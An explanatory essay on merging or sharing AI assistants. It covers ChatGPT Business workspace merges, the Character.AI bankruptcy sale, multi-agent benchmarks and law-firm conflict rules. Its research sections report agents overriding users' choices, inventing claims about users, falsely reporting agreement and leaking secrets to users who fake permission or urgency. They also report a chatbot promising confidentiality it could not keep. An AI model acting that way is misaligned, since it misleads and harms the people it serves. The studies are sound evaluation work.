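Both workspaces hold the same person's records, so merging them is very different from merging Ana's assistant with Ben's. The two cases are most alike when someone has used ChatGPT both at home and at work, because the merged assistant then has two sets of facts and habits for that user. OpenAI documents what happens to the data, but we can't tell from that how the assistant behaves afterwards.

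### What moves and what doesn't

OpenAI changed its description of the merge during 2026, so each statement needs a date. The early June version of *Managing workspace lifecycle and migration in ChatGPT Business* has the fullest list. *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* covers memories as of mid-July, and the general FAQ for *ChatGPT Business* has newer wording from late October.

| Part of the personal workspace | What happens to it | Date of the statement |
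|---|---|---|
| Chats | They move, though in rare cases old or very long ones may be lost | June |
| Memories | They move, and ChatGPT keeps building on them | July |
| Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with instructions and files) | They move | June |
| Custom instructions | OpenAI deletes them | June |
| Plugins | OpenAI deletes them | June |
| The workspace itself | OpenAI deactivates and hides it, but keeps its data | October |

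The last row shows the main change. In June and July, OpenAI still told customers that it deleted the personal workspace after a merge. Older guides repeat this, including the University of St. Thomas' *ChatGPT Account Migration Guide*, which warns staff of permanent deletion.

The rows from June may be out of date too. In October, OpenAI wrote that a merge copies "supported content" and told customers to review the exclusions before merging. A merge may now leave custom instructions behind in the hidden workspace instead of deleting them, but the merged assistant still wouldn't have them.

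The row on custom GPTs will soon matter less because OpenAI is retiring them on all plans and recommends plugins as replacements, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. The retirement date is December 11, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026). If merges still delete plugins, anyone who converts a custom GPT into a plugin should save a copy of its instructions before merging.

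Even the parts that should move may not move completely. In *Migration from Personal to Workspace*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the merged workspace contained an old snapshot of their saved memories. It still referred to a business the customer had moved away from months earlier, and newer memories were missing. None of the scheduled tasks had moved. OpenAI's support staff said memories should migrate, but couldn't tell whether this migration had finished. This is only one person's account, but a fault like this could be serious for Ben, because an old snapshot might contain memories he has since deleted.

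### Memories without instructions

If the June list is still accurate, a merge keeps what ChatGPT has learned about a user but drops the user's standing instructions. Ana's assistant would still have her clients and favourite airline in memory, but it would lose her instruction to answer in at most three sentences. She would probably notice within a day and paste the instruction back in, as the University of St. Thomas advises its staff to do.

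Losing a restriction is more dangerous, because nothing looks wrong until the assistant breaks it. Suppose the assistant remembers that Ana may sell her share, and her custom instructions tell it never to mention this in anything it writes for the firm. After the merge, the memory is in the firm's workspace but the instruction is gone. If Ana then asks for a letter to the bank about the firm's plans, only the model's general discretion keeps the possible sale out of it.

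Instructions inside a custom GPT move along with it. The same sentence could therefore survive or disappear depending on where Ana typed it.

These priorities are odd, given where the two kinds of record come from. In the audit cited in *Always-On Agents*, ChatGPT had created nearly all the memories without the user asking it to. Users write custom instructions themselves, so if a merge could keep only one of the two, keeping the instructions would usually respect the user's wishes better.

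### What the employer controls

A Business workspace needs at least two paid seats, so Ana and Ben could meet that minimum by themselves. Suppose Ana sets one up and becomes its owner, and Ben joins and merges his personal workspace into it. Ben's assistant still has the same user, and by default Ana can't see his private chats, but she now controls whether he can use the assistant.

As the owner, Ana can remove Ben, which ends his access immediately. An early November version of OpenAI's *Managing members, seat types, and roles in ChatGPT Business* states that nothing moves back to a personal workspace when a member leaves. Business members have no self-service export, so Ben would have to download his data before merging. Otherwise, a quarrel with Ana could end his access to years of chats that predate the firm's workspace.

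Ana can also switch off memory for the whole workspace. According to OpenAI's July wording, this deletes members' saved memories. She might do it for a reason unrelated to Ben, such as a client's privacy rules, and his assistant would still lose everything it had saved about him.

ChatGPT might relearn some of this if she switched memory back on. OpenAI's 25 June 2026 release notes for *ChatGPT Business* describe an improved memory that draws on past chats as well as saved details. But recalling anything Ben had asked it to remember would then depend on finding the right old conversation.

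Employers have more control on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI sells to larger organisations. The organisation owns and manages the conversations and files in its workspace, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* (early November). If Ben merged his personal workspace into his employer's, a chat he had at home about his divorce would come under his employer's policies.

Access rules in a pooled store keep Ana from reading Ben's records, but she can still switch off the assistant that uses them. A merge can therefore preserve every fact and preference and still make the assistant less dependable for its user, because someone else can now turn it off.

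### Merges that ChatGPT doesn't offer

Ana and Ben can't use ChatGPT's own tools to turn their two assistants into one. OpenAI explains in *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* (late October) that it doesn't support fully merging two accounts. Ana can export her conversations and upload the file to a new chat in Ben's personal account, but ChatGPT can use the file only as reference in that chat. Her memories and custom instructions don't transfer.

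Ben could also stay signed in to both accounts and switch between them. In early November, OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* said that switching shares no memory or conversation history between them. Customers also can't merge one Business workspace into another, according to the October FAQ, or transfer memories to another member of the same workspace, according to the July FAQ.

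These limits prevent some useful merges. If Ana and Ben's firm joined another firm, the two firms couldn't merge their Business workspaces. If Ben retired, Ana couldn't take over what his assistant had learned about his clients unless he wrote it down.

They also frustrate people who want to combine only their own records. In *Combining knowledge from separate accounts*, another forum post, a business owner asks for a single memory across a personal and a company workspace, and to be able to choose individual chats and memories. The Business merge would combine the owner's memories, but it doesn't let customers choose individual chats, projects or files.

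The same limits prevent most of the failures that researchers found in pooled memories. Ben's assistant can't retrieve Ana's password from memory if her memories never enter his account. The uploaded file is an exception because it contains Ana's own words and Ben can open it. She would have to remove every conversation about the sale before giving him the file.

### The sale of Character.AI

A user's records can also pass to a new company without merging with anyone else's. Character.AI, a service for talking with chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and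 ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash.

This is a transfer rather than a merge, since users are supposed to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories while a different company takes control of them. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

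The terms exclude the accounts and associated data of users under 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites the state attorneys general, who count more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. If those figures are right, about 19 million American accounts would pass to the buyer. The exclusion could also miss children who gave a false age.

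Forty-two attorneys general moved to block a sale in November because of the risk to children's privacy. Earlier that month, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted. Character.AI denies selling user data to a data buyer and says the data moves so that people can keep using the service. This benefits users, but the buyer still receives their private conversations.

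Some of those users may have believed that nobody else would ever see their chats. During a test by consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

This looks like a commitment to a user, but the chatbot had no power to keep it, because the company stored the chats and could try to sell them. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake if it assured her that her chats would always be hers, and preserving that promise in a merge wouldn't make it true.

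### Who agrees to the change

On ChatGPT Business, users choose whether to merge their personal workspace into their employer's. Joining the employer's workspace doesn't merge anything automatically, according to OpenAI's November wording. The choice may not always be clear, though. In *Business upgrade from Plus made Personal workspace disappear*, a customer who set up a workspace for two people reports that their personal chats moved into it, although they never meant to merge permanently.

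Enterprise members, and members of the similar Edu plan for universities, may have to merge their personal workspace or else export its data and deactivate it. This applies if their account uses an email address on a domain that the organisation has verified. They have seven days to do so, and can't use the organisation's workspace until they have. Administrators can't turn this requirement off. WashU, a university in St. Louis, tells staff in this position to migrate their content or to export and delete it.

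Character.AI's users have no comparable choice. The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The 39 states, the District of Columbia and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how user data may be sold. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

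Even when a user freely chooses to merge, the other people mentioned in their chats have no say. If Ana merges her personal workspace into her firm's, her chats about Ben's divorce move too, and ChatGPT gives Ben no chance to object. Ana can't exclude individual chats from the merge, so she would have to delete the ones about Ben beforehand.

### What users can reverse

OpenAI offers no way to move content from the Business workspace back into the personal one. But the merge is partly reversible, because OpenAI now keeps the personal workspace. If the Business workspace is later deactivated, for example after the firm cancels its subscription, the user can reactivate the original personal workspace and its data.

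This restores the earlier assistant instead of separating the merged one. If Ben merged in January and the firm closed its workspace in December, he would get back the January version, without anything it learned after that. OpenAI describes this recovery for people whose Business workspace is deactivated, so Ben shouldn't count on it if he leaves while Ana keeps the workspace running.

Character.AI's users would have even fewer alternatives after a sale, because the new owner would run the only service where their characters and chats continue.

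The hidden copy also makes deletion less certain. If Ben merges in January and deletes his chats about the divorce in March, reactivating his personal workspace would presumably bring them back. He should delete them, along with any memories of the divorce, before he merges, while there is only one copy.

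## One agent for everyone compared with one agent each

ChatGPT Business merges two workspaces that belong to the same person, but Ana and Ben are two people who want to share one assistant. So far, their only reason is that one assistant costs less than two. They would have a better reason if a shared agent did the work better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) tests whether it does, using simulated tasks in which several people need the same limited resource.

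They compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They ran the teams with and without a way to send each other messages. The 77 scenarios cover four settings:

- 25 in which the jobs of 4 to 16 users share one computing budget
- 24 in which agents at a clinic's front desks book urgent patients into a full calendar
- 25 in which personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip
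- 3 in which programmers need the same few test machines before a software release

The table compares coordinators with teams that could send messages for two of the five models. The first three rows give the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. The last row gives the share of runs in which the final order or booking honoured one user's particular request.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
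|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, one test machine | 79% | 65% | 79% | 55% |
| Software release, two test machines | 98–100% | 89–91% | 99–100% | 89% |
| Group meals and trips | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Without messages, the teams failed completely in two of the four settings. But in the computing setting, the team outscored the coordinator in 20 of the 122 combinations of model and scenario. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone.

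The clinic setting shows one advantage of a single agent. Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks one desk to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls another desk about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put Dennis on an antibiotic. Together, the calls mean he needs the test today. A single coordinator takes both calls, but in a team, the agent that learns about the antibiotic has to tell the agent handling the blood test.

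Sonnet 5 teams missed the deadline for 13% of urgent patients when the facts about each patient came in a single call, and for 55% when the facts were split across two calls. Opus 5 teams missed it for about a quarter either way, so split facts were not their main problem. Paliskara and colleagues kept only clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80% of the time. The clinic results are therefore better evidence of how teams fail than of how much worse they are.

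### Why the teams did worse

As teams grew, a smaller share of their agents took any action at all. In 96% of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents sharing the computing budget, no agent tried to do anything in the final third of the night, even though users' jobs were still competing for the budget.

In the meal and trip scenarios, the agents did a lot but coordinated badly. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, but in his notes he asks the team not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes will do. The group's order costs $91.90 if it follows his wishes, so swapping in even one certified dish for him would exceed the budget.

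Across all 25 meals and trips, someone sent the key request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order. But the request reached that agent's prompt before it ordered in only 47–67% of those runs, because messages arrive only between an agent's turns. The order met the request 56–68% of the time when it arrived in time, and 19–36% of the time otherwise. Late messages therefore explain part of the failure, but agents also ignored many requests that arrived in time.

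Agents often changed each other's work. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent removed something a user had asked for or made a similar change for the worse. One run with Sonnet 5 had 519 such changes. Of the changes for the worse that Opus 5 agents made to another user's items, 97% came before any message from that user's agent.

In 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5, an agent also made a claim about a user's wishes, health or circumstances that nothing available to it supported. Another copy of Opus 5 identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also didn't establish that invented claims or overridden choices caused the worse results.

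### Totals and fair shares

An allocation can have a good total across all users and still give one of them nothing. In one computing scenario, four users want 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million. Nadia has 40 jobs for Monday's launch review, which need 72 million. Viktor has 10 runs for a paper, which need 54 million, and each run adds less than the one before. Omar has 40 routine checks, which need 72 million. Rosa has a two-stage job that needs 90 million and can wait until Friday.

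One plan that respects these priorities uses 99 million tokens and completes all of Nadia's jobs, 5 of Viktor's, and none of Omar's or Rosa's. If each user instead gets 25 million tokens, Nadia finishes 13 jobs, Viktor 4 and Omar 13. Rosa still finishes none, assuming each of her stages needs about 45 million tokens.

Jain's index is a common measure of how even such outcomes are. If x is the share of their work that each of n users gets done, the index is

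(sum of the x's)² / (n × sum of the squared x's)

It equals 1 when everyone does equally well and 1/n when one person gets everything. The plan that favours Nadia scores 1.5² / (4 × 1.25) = 0.45, and the equal split scores about 0.74. But a plan that finished only a tenth of each person's work would score 1, so the score means little without the total amount of work finished. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) notes that there are several formal criteria for fair division and none is universally accepted.

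Paliskara and colleagues weighted each user's jobs by priority, so a coordinator scored higher when it neglected Rosa to help Nadia. Likewise, in the hardest software release scenario, the best plan completes three people's changes and drops all of the fourth person's.

Teams didn't reliably protect everyone either. Opus 5 teams left someone out in 13% of the meals and trips they actually ordered or booked, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 28%. The clinic's measure is stricter. If an agent moved a routine patient to make room for an urgent one, the booking counted as a success only if the routine patient also got a new appointment.

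Ana and Ben own a firm together, and neither has priority over the other. If Ana's clients pay more, a shared assistant that tries to maximise the firm's income could put her meetings first whenever their plans clash. Each decision would look sensible, but over a year Ben might lose nearly every clash. They would notice this only if the assistant recorded whose requests it put off, as well as how much work it did.

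### Improving the team instead

Some of the teams' problems had simpler solutions than switching to a single agent. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents more detailed instructions, for example to book an urgent patient before messaging anyone and to look for routine appointments they could move. With these instructions, the Opus 5 teams handled 95.3% of urgent patients successfully, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The coordinator didn't get the extra instructions and might have improved with them too.

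In the software release with one test machine, Opus 5 teams rose from 65% to 97% of the best possible value when every agent knew the release manager's order of importance, while Sonnet 5 teams rose only from 55% to 67%. The coordinator scored 79%, but this is again not a fair comparison because nobody told it the order.

Adding a team leader without guidance lowered both teams' scores to 38% and 44%. With a leader, the official order, and an instruction to drop the last item immediately, they reached 95% and 96%. These last tests had only five runs per scenario, compared with about twenty for most of the main tests.

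Written rules were less effective for the meals and trips. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to order until everyone had chosen and not to change another user's items without permission. With these rules, the share of runs that honoured the key request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the shares for their coordinators. Opus 5 agents still made 93% of their harmful changes to other users' items before those users' agents had sent any message.

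A software rule that blocked agents from placing orders while they had unread messages worked better than a rule in the prompt. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with the software rule, the agents honoured the request in 73% of runs with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Without any change, they did so in 46% and 30% of repeated runs, so the improvement due to the rule was 27 and 32 percentage points.

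Ana and Ben could therefore keep separate assistants and still avoid some of these failures. Software could stop either assistant from booking a shared trip before it has read the other assistant's messages, and Ana and Ben could decide in advance which kinds of requests take priority.

### What a shared agent gets wrong

A coordinator can do better than a team of agents and still serve several people badly. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models serve several users at once. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, first appeared in April and included newer models by November.

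They describe the task as a decision problem with several principals. Each user i has a utility Uᵢ, which measures how well a response serves that user, and a weight wᵢ, which depends on the user's authority. Each user also has private information, and everyone shares some common information. In its simplest form, the agent's goal is to maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

using only responses that break no access rule. How to choose the weights is a separate problem, which becomes harder if the users disagree about the facts. The access rules are absolute. An answer that mentions Ana's possible sale might help Ben enormously, but the agent must rule it out before it adds up any benefits.

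Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't prepare models for this. The training conversations have a single "user" role, and preference training usually scores each answer with one number. This does little to teach a model that the same answer can be good for Ana and bad for Ben.

The benchmark turns the problem into three kinds of test:

- In the instruction tests, 2 to 10 users make requests, and the user with more authority takes priority if they conflict. One score measures whether the model chooses the right requests, and another whether it carries out the instructions.
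- In the access tests, the prompt lists who may see a protected resource. The privacy score falls when the model reveals it to anyone else, and the utility score falls when the model fails to give it to someone on the list.
- In the meeting tests, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of them, it learns about some people's availability only if it asks.

The table shows the scores of five models, in percent.

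| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

Models are improving quickly on these tests. In a summary of an earlier version, *Muses-Bench*, the best average was 85.6% and the best meeting score was 64.8%. GLM-5.3 now averages 90.5%, and newer models may do better.

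The models followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. These conflicts were simpler than many of Ana's and Ben's, because the prompt specified which user had more authority. Ranking users by authority doesn't resolve a conflict between two owners with equal authority.

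Few models combined privacy with usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to the wrong people, but it failed to serve about two in five of the people who were entitled to an answer. Sonnet 4.5 served nearly everyone who was entitled to one, but it disclosed something to the wrong person in 36% of the scenarios.

Privacy also tended to weaken during a conversation. Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds. In many scenarios, the unauthorised users pretended to have permission, claimed the request was urgent, or played a role. Claude 3.5 Haiku once refused to open a vault but later revealed its secret session number, while still insisting that access was forbidden.

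### Several users compared with one

Yang and colleagues also tested whether serving several people caused these mistakes. For four models, they repeated the access tests with only one user talking to the agent at a time. Each cell below gives the score with several users, then the score with one.

| Model | Privacy, several / one | Utility, several / one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 / 89.6 | 97.4 / 100.0 |
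| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 / 68.1 | 60.3 / 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 / 94.0 | 55.1 / 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 / 88.5 | 89.6 / 98.8 |

All four models served entitled users better when nobody else was in the conversation, but sharing an agent didn't always weaken privacy. Sonnet 4.5 leaked more private information with several users present, whereas the other three leaked more when alone with the unauthorised user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users acted as a cue for those three to follow the rules.

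The meeting tests had a clearer result. Yang and colleagues kept the participants and their calendars the same but let one organiser speak for everyone. Every model's success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2's rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the calendars were known from the start. The models evidently had more trouble keeping track of what several people had said than finding a time.

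A shared agent can also report agreement that doesn't exist. Llama-3-70B said that a meeting at 10:30 on Wednesday suited everyone, just after one participant had said he could come only at 11:00 or 14:00. A separate agent for that participant could have objected, but a shared agent may have no other agent to correct its mistakes about what users said.

More explicit rules didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues listed each user's identity and authority and added a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score for carrying out instructions rose 7.3 points, but Sonnet 4.5's fell 5.8 points.

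These scores come from invented organisations and simulated users. Meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users, so the absolute scores may not carry over to real offices.

### Separate agents also leak

Separate assistants can still reveal secrets, because Ana's and Ben's assistants would have to talk to each other to plan a trip or divide a budget. *Loose Lips* (2026) finds that agents disclose private memories in such conversations, and disclose more over more rounds. Models that put more emphasis on completing the task also leaked more. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants in conversations with several people and found that every model revealed sensitive information in a substantial share of them.

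Separate assistants do limit when a leak can happen, because Ben's can't mention the sale unless Ana's has already told it.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) introduces ShareMem, a design that keeps each user's agent and preferences separate but lets agents share what they have learned about doing tasks. Ben's assistant could learn from Ana's how to change a train ticket and still choose the seat Ben likes. This would give them some of the benefits of a merge without giving either agent access to the other user's preferences. It wouldn't resolve conflicts between users, such as when Ana and Ben both want the last ticket.

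### What Ana and Ben would gain and lose

The coordinators in these experiments were ordinary models, not merged versions of adapted agents. They received everyone's requests at the start, each labelled with the requester's name. In the meal scenario, the coordinator could also read every colleague's notes on food and health, in files named after their owners. A merged assistant with unlabelled memories or averaged preferences would start with less reliable information about who wanted what.

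The coordinators also had no earlier promises to keep. Darius's note is a standing instruction, and the high scores for meals and trips suggest that a shared agent can follow such instructions when it knows whose they are. But no user in *Worse Together* had asked an agent to keep something from the others, and a coordinator lost no points for telling one user about another. Muses-Bench tests confidentiality, but as a rule in the prompt about who may see a resource, not as a promise to someone who has relied on it for months.

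For shared tasks, a single agent would see both Ana's and Ben's calendars and wouldn't have to wait for another assistant to read a message. It would probably use fewer tokens too. In Paliskara and colleagues' comparison, messaging teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through 74 of the scenarios, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements, which included coordinators and teams without messages.

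If Ana and Ben, who own a firm together, replaced their separate assistants with a shared one, each would lose an assistant that acts only for them, as clients expect a lawyer to. For example, Ben might want to spend the firm's last £5,000 on a new website, while Ana wants to spend it on a trade fair. Separate assistants can each make the best case for their own user, but a shared assistant has to make both cases and may also choose between them. Its choice might be better for the firm, but neither owner could count on it to take their side.

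These losses matter less for a dinner order than for the sale of Ana's share, so Ana and Ben could use one coordinator for the firm's calendar, travel and budget, and keep their own assistants for everything else. Each would decide what to pass on to the coordinator, and Ana's assistant would never send it anything about the sale.

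## What merging law firms owe their clients

Law firms have rules for the kind of conflict that Ana's and Ben's instructions create. Suppose one firm represents the buyer of a business, another represents the seller, and the two firms merge before their clients agree on a price. The merged firm then represents both sides. It knows the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay, and each client expects it to negotiate the best terms for them.

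Ana and Ben would be in the same position if they merged their assistants while negotiating with each other. Say Ana has finally told Ben that she wants to sell, and he has offered to buy her share. She is asking for £280,000 but has told her assistant in confidence that she would accept £200,000. Ben has told his assistant that he would pay up to £250,000. Each assistant has promised its user the best possible price. While the assistants are still exchanging offers, Ana and Ben merge them to save money.

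American states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts. Four of these rules matter in a merger, and firms encounter them roughly in numerical order.

### Looking for conflicts without revealing secrets

Before two firms merge, they have to compare their clients, but the clients' affairs are confidential. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* therefore has an exception. Lawyers may reveal information to detect and resolve conflicts of interest when a firm's membership or ownership changes, but only if this doesn't compromise attorney-client privilege or otherwise prejudice the client.

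Opponents of the exception wanted lawyers to get each client's informed consent first, according to the ABA Journal's *Model Rule Change Recognizes Need for Conflicts Checks Before Lawyers Move*. The ABA instead added limits in its commentary. Firms should wait until they have had substantive discussions about merging, and should use the information only as needed to deal with conflicts.

Sometimes just revealing that a client has consulted a lawyer is damaging. The ABA's commentary gives the examples of a company planning a takeover that it hasn't announced and a person who asks about divorce before telling their spouse. In such cases the lawyer needs the client's consent even for the conflict check.

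Ana was in this position until she told Ben about the sale. A separate program could have checked for conflicts by reading a list of each assistant's current tasks and the people involved, without showing either user the other's memory store. But even the result "conflict found" would have alerted Ben, who didn't know that he and Ana were opposed on anything. So the program would have had to report the conflict to Ana alone and let her decline the merge without giving a reason.

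### Consent from both clients

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7* covers conflicts between current clients. A conflict exists if representing one client will be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's other responsibilities will materially limit the lawyer's work for a client. A firm that represents both sides of a sale has both kinds of conflict.

Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, which follows the ABA's rule closely, a lawyer can continue despite a conflict only on four conditions:

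- The lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent each client competently and diligently.
- The law doesn't prohibit it.
- Neither client is making a claim against the other in the same lawsuit or similar proceeding.
- Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

The third condition rules out representing both sides of a lawsuit, even if everyone agrees. A sale isn't a lawsuit, so the answer depends mainly on the first condition and on consent. Under the comments on the rule, one lawyer can't represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally antagonistic, but can if their interests generally align, for example to help two people set up a business.

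Ana and Ben fall between these cases. Both want the firm to survive the sale, but whatever one gains on the price, the other loses. Leveque points out in *A Clumsy Couple* that the drafters of the Model Rules mostly had litigators in mind, which may be why the line is less clear for deals.

Informed consent can also be impossible to get. Suppose Ana plans to start a competing business after the sale. Ben can't judge the risk of sharing an assistant with her unless he knows this, and the assistant can't tell him without betraying her confidence. According to the comments, a lawyer who can't make the necessary disclosure can't properly ask for consent.

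Asking for blanket consent in advance doesn't solve this. Under the comments, general, open-ended consent is ordinarily ineffective because the client probably didn't understand the risks. LexPlug's *Western Sugar Coop v. Archer Daniels Midland Co* summarises a dispute in which a firm ended up suing its own client after a merger. The general waiver that the client had signed sixteen years earlier didn't help the firm. By this standard, a line in an assistant's terms of service about possible future merges would not count as Ana's consent to this one.

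Clients can also revoke their consent at any time. If a joint representation breaks down, the lawyer ordinarily has to stop representing everyone involved. Under the same rule, if Ana and Ben shared an assistant for the sale and then fell out over the price, both would lose it when they most needed help.

### Former clients and screening

A lawyer owes less to a former client than to a current one. *The 'Hot Potato' Rule* (Fucile, 2026) explains that a current client can veto any work against them, even on an unrelated matter. Under Rule 1.9, a former client can generally do so only if the new matter is the same as the old one or substantially related to it, and the two clients' interests are materially adverse. But even after the representation ends, a lawyer can't use or reveal a former client's information to that client's disadvantage unless it has become generally known (Bloomberg Law,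 *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*).

If the merged firm dropped the seller halfway through the sale, the seller would become a former client in that same matter. Rule 1.9 alone would still require the firm to get the seller's consent to continue representing the buyer.

The firm also can't simply give the two clients to different lawyers, because under Rule 1.10 one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for the whole firm. The North Carolina State Bar's *Highly Contagious* explains that a firm is essentially one lawyer for purposes of loyalty.

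The main exception is screening, in which the firm keeps a lawyer away from a case and its files. It is meant for lawyers who bring a conflict from an old firm. Screening doesn't require the client's informed consent, according to an ABA comment quoted in the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.10*. However, the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* states that the firm should notify the former client and describe the screening procedures.

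States limit the screening exception in different ways. An opinion in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* allows screening for lawyers who join a firm, but not to shield existing members from each other's conflicts. In California, screening works only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the same or a related matter, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *Can You Be Disqualified Because of Someone Else's Former Client* (2025). NWSidebar's *Court of Appeals Affirms Disqualification for Former Client Conflict* (2025) describes a Washington case in which the court disqualified a whole firm that was suing a vehicle dealer after a lawyer defending the dealer joined the firm.

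Screening is a poor fit for a merger because it deals with conflicts involving a lawyer's former clients. When firms merge, both clients usually stay with the merged firm, so the conflict is between two current clients, and the firm needs their consent.

### Why a firm can't drop one client to keep another

Courts have ruled against firms that drop the less valuable client just before a merger to escape the conflict. The best-known ruling is *Picker International, Inc. v. Varian Associates, Inc.* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Jones Day was representing Picker in a patent suit against Varian. Picker had been a client since 1911 and had brought the firm over a hundred cases in fifteen years. In late 1986, Jones Day agreed to merge with McDougall, Hersh & Scott, a Chicago firm that represented Varian in five other matters.

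Varian learned about the merger from a newspaper. McDougall asked it to consent and offered elaborate screening, but Varian refused. Five days before the merger, McDougall said it would stop representing Varian in all matters from the day before the firms combined.

The judge disqualified the merged firm from the suit, writing that a firm "may not drop a client like a hot potato". The rule on current clients would be worthless if a firm could turn any inconvenient client into a former one by quitting. Asking for consent would become a threat, since a client who refused would lose its lawyer. The judge also feared that public confidence would suffer if lawyers could exchange a client for a more lucrative one. She accepted that the ruling might hurt Picker, but the alternative would have hurt Varian, and neither company had done anything wrong.

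The Federal Circuit agreed on appeal in *Picker International, Inc. v. Varian Associates, Inc.* (1989), holding that a merged firm would violate its duty of loyalty if it chose which clients to keep after the merger. Some of McDougall's lawyers had agreed to continue working for Varian in a personal capacity. The court didn't count this as Varian's consent, because Varian had accepted the arrangement under duress. One judge dissented and would have weighed the harm to both clients instead of applying what he saw as an automatic rule.

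Fucile explains that there are exceptions. If a client buys a company that its own law firm is suing on behalf of another client, the conflict is "thrust upon" the firm, which may then be able to choose between the two clients. Law firm mergers generally don't qualify, presumably because the firms bring the conflict on themselves.

Lawyers disagree about how far the hot potato rule reaches, and courts have applied it mostly in litigation. The ABA's Formal Opinion 516, reprinted in the American Inns of Court's *2025 Legal Ethics Update* (2025), reads the Model Rules as letting a lawyer withdraw for any reason, including to avoid a conflict, as long as this doesn't significantly harm the client's interests in the matter at hand. The opinion traces the hot potato rule to judges' common law on loyalty rather than to the Model Rules. According to the ABA Journal's *When are lawyers barred from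 dropping clients because of 'materially adverse' effect*, two of the committee's ten members dissented, partly because they thought the opinion said too little about dropping a client in a business deal.

Even under the permissive view, a firm would struggle to justify leaving the seller in the middle of a sale. The opinion's examples of serious harm include a deal that collapses or loses value while the client looks for another lawyer.

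### Handing a duty to someone else

Contract law has a similar rule for duties in general. People can often delegate a duty, but they remain liable for it unless the person they owe it to agrees to release them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) sets out this rule for the United States.

Suppose a decorator agrees to paint Ana's office and passes the job to a friend, who never turns up. Ana can still hold the decorator to the contract unless she agreed to accept the friend as a replacement, which lawyers call a novation.

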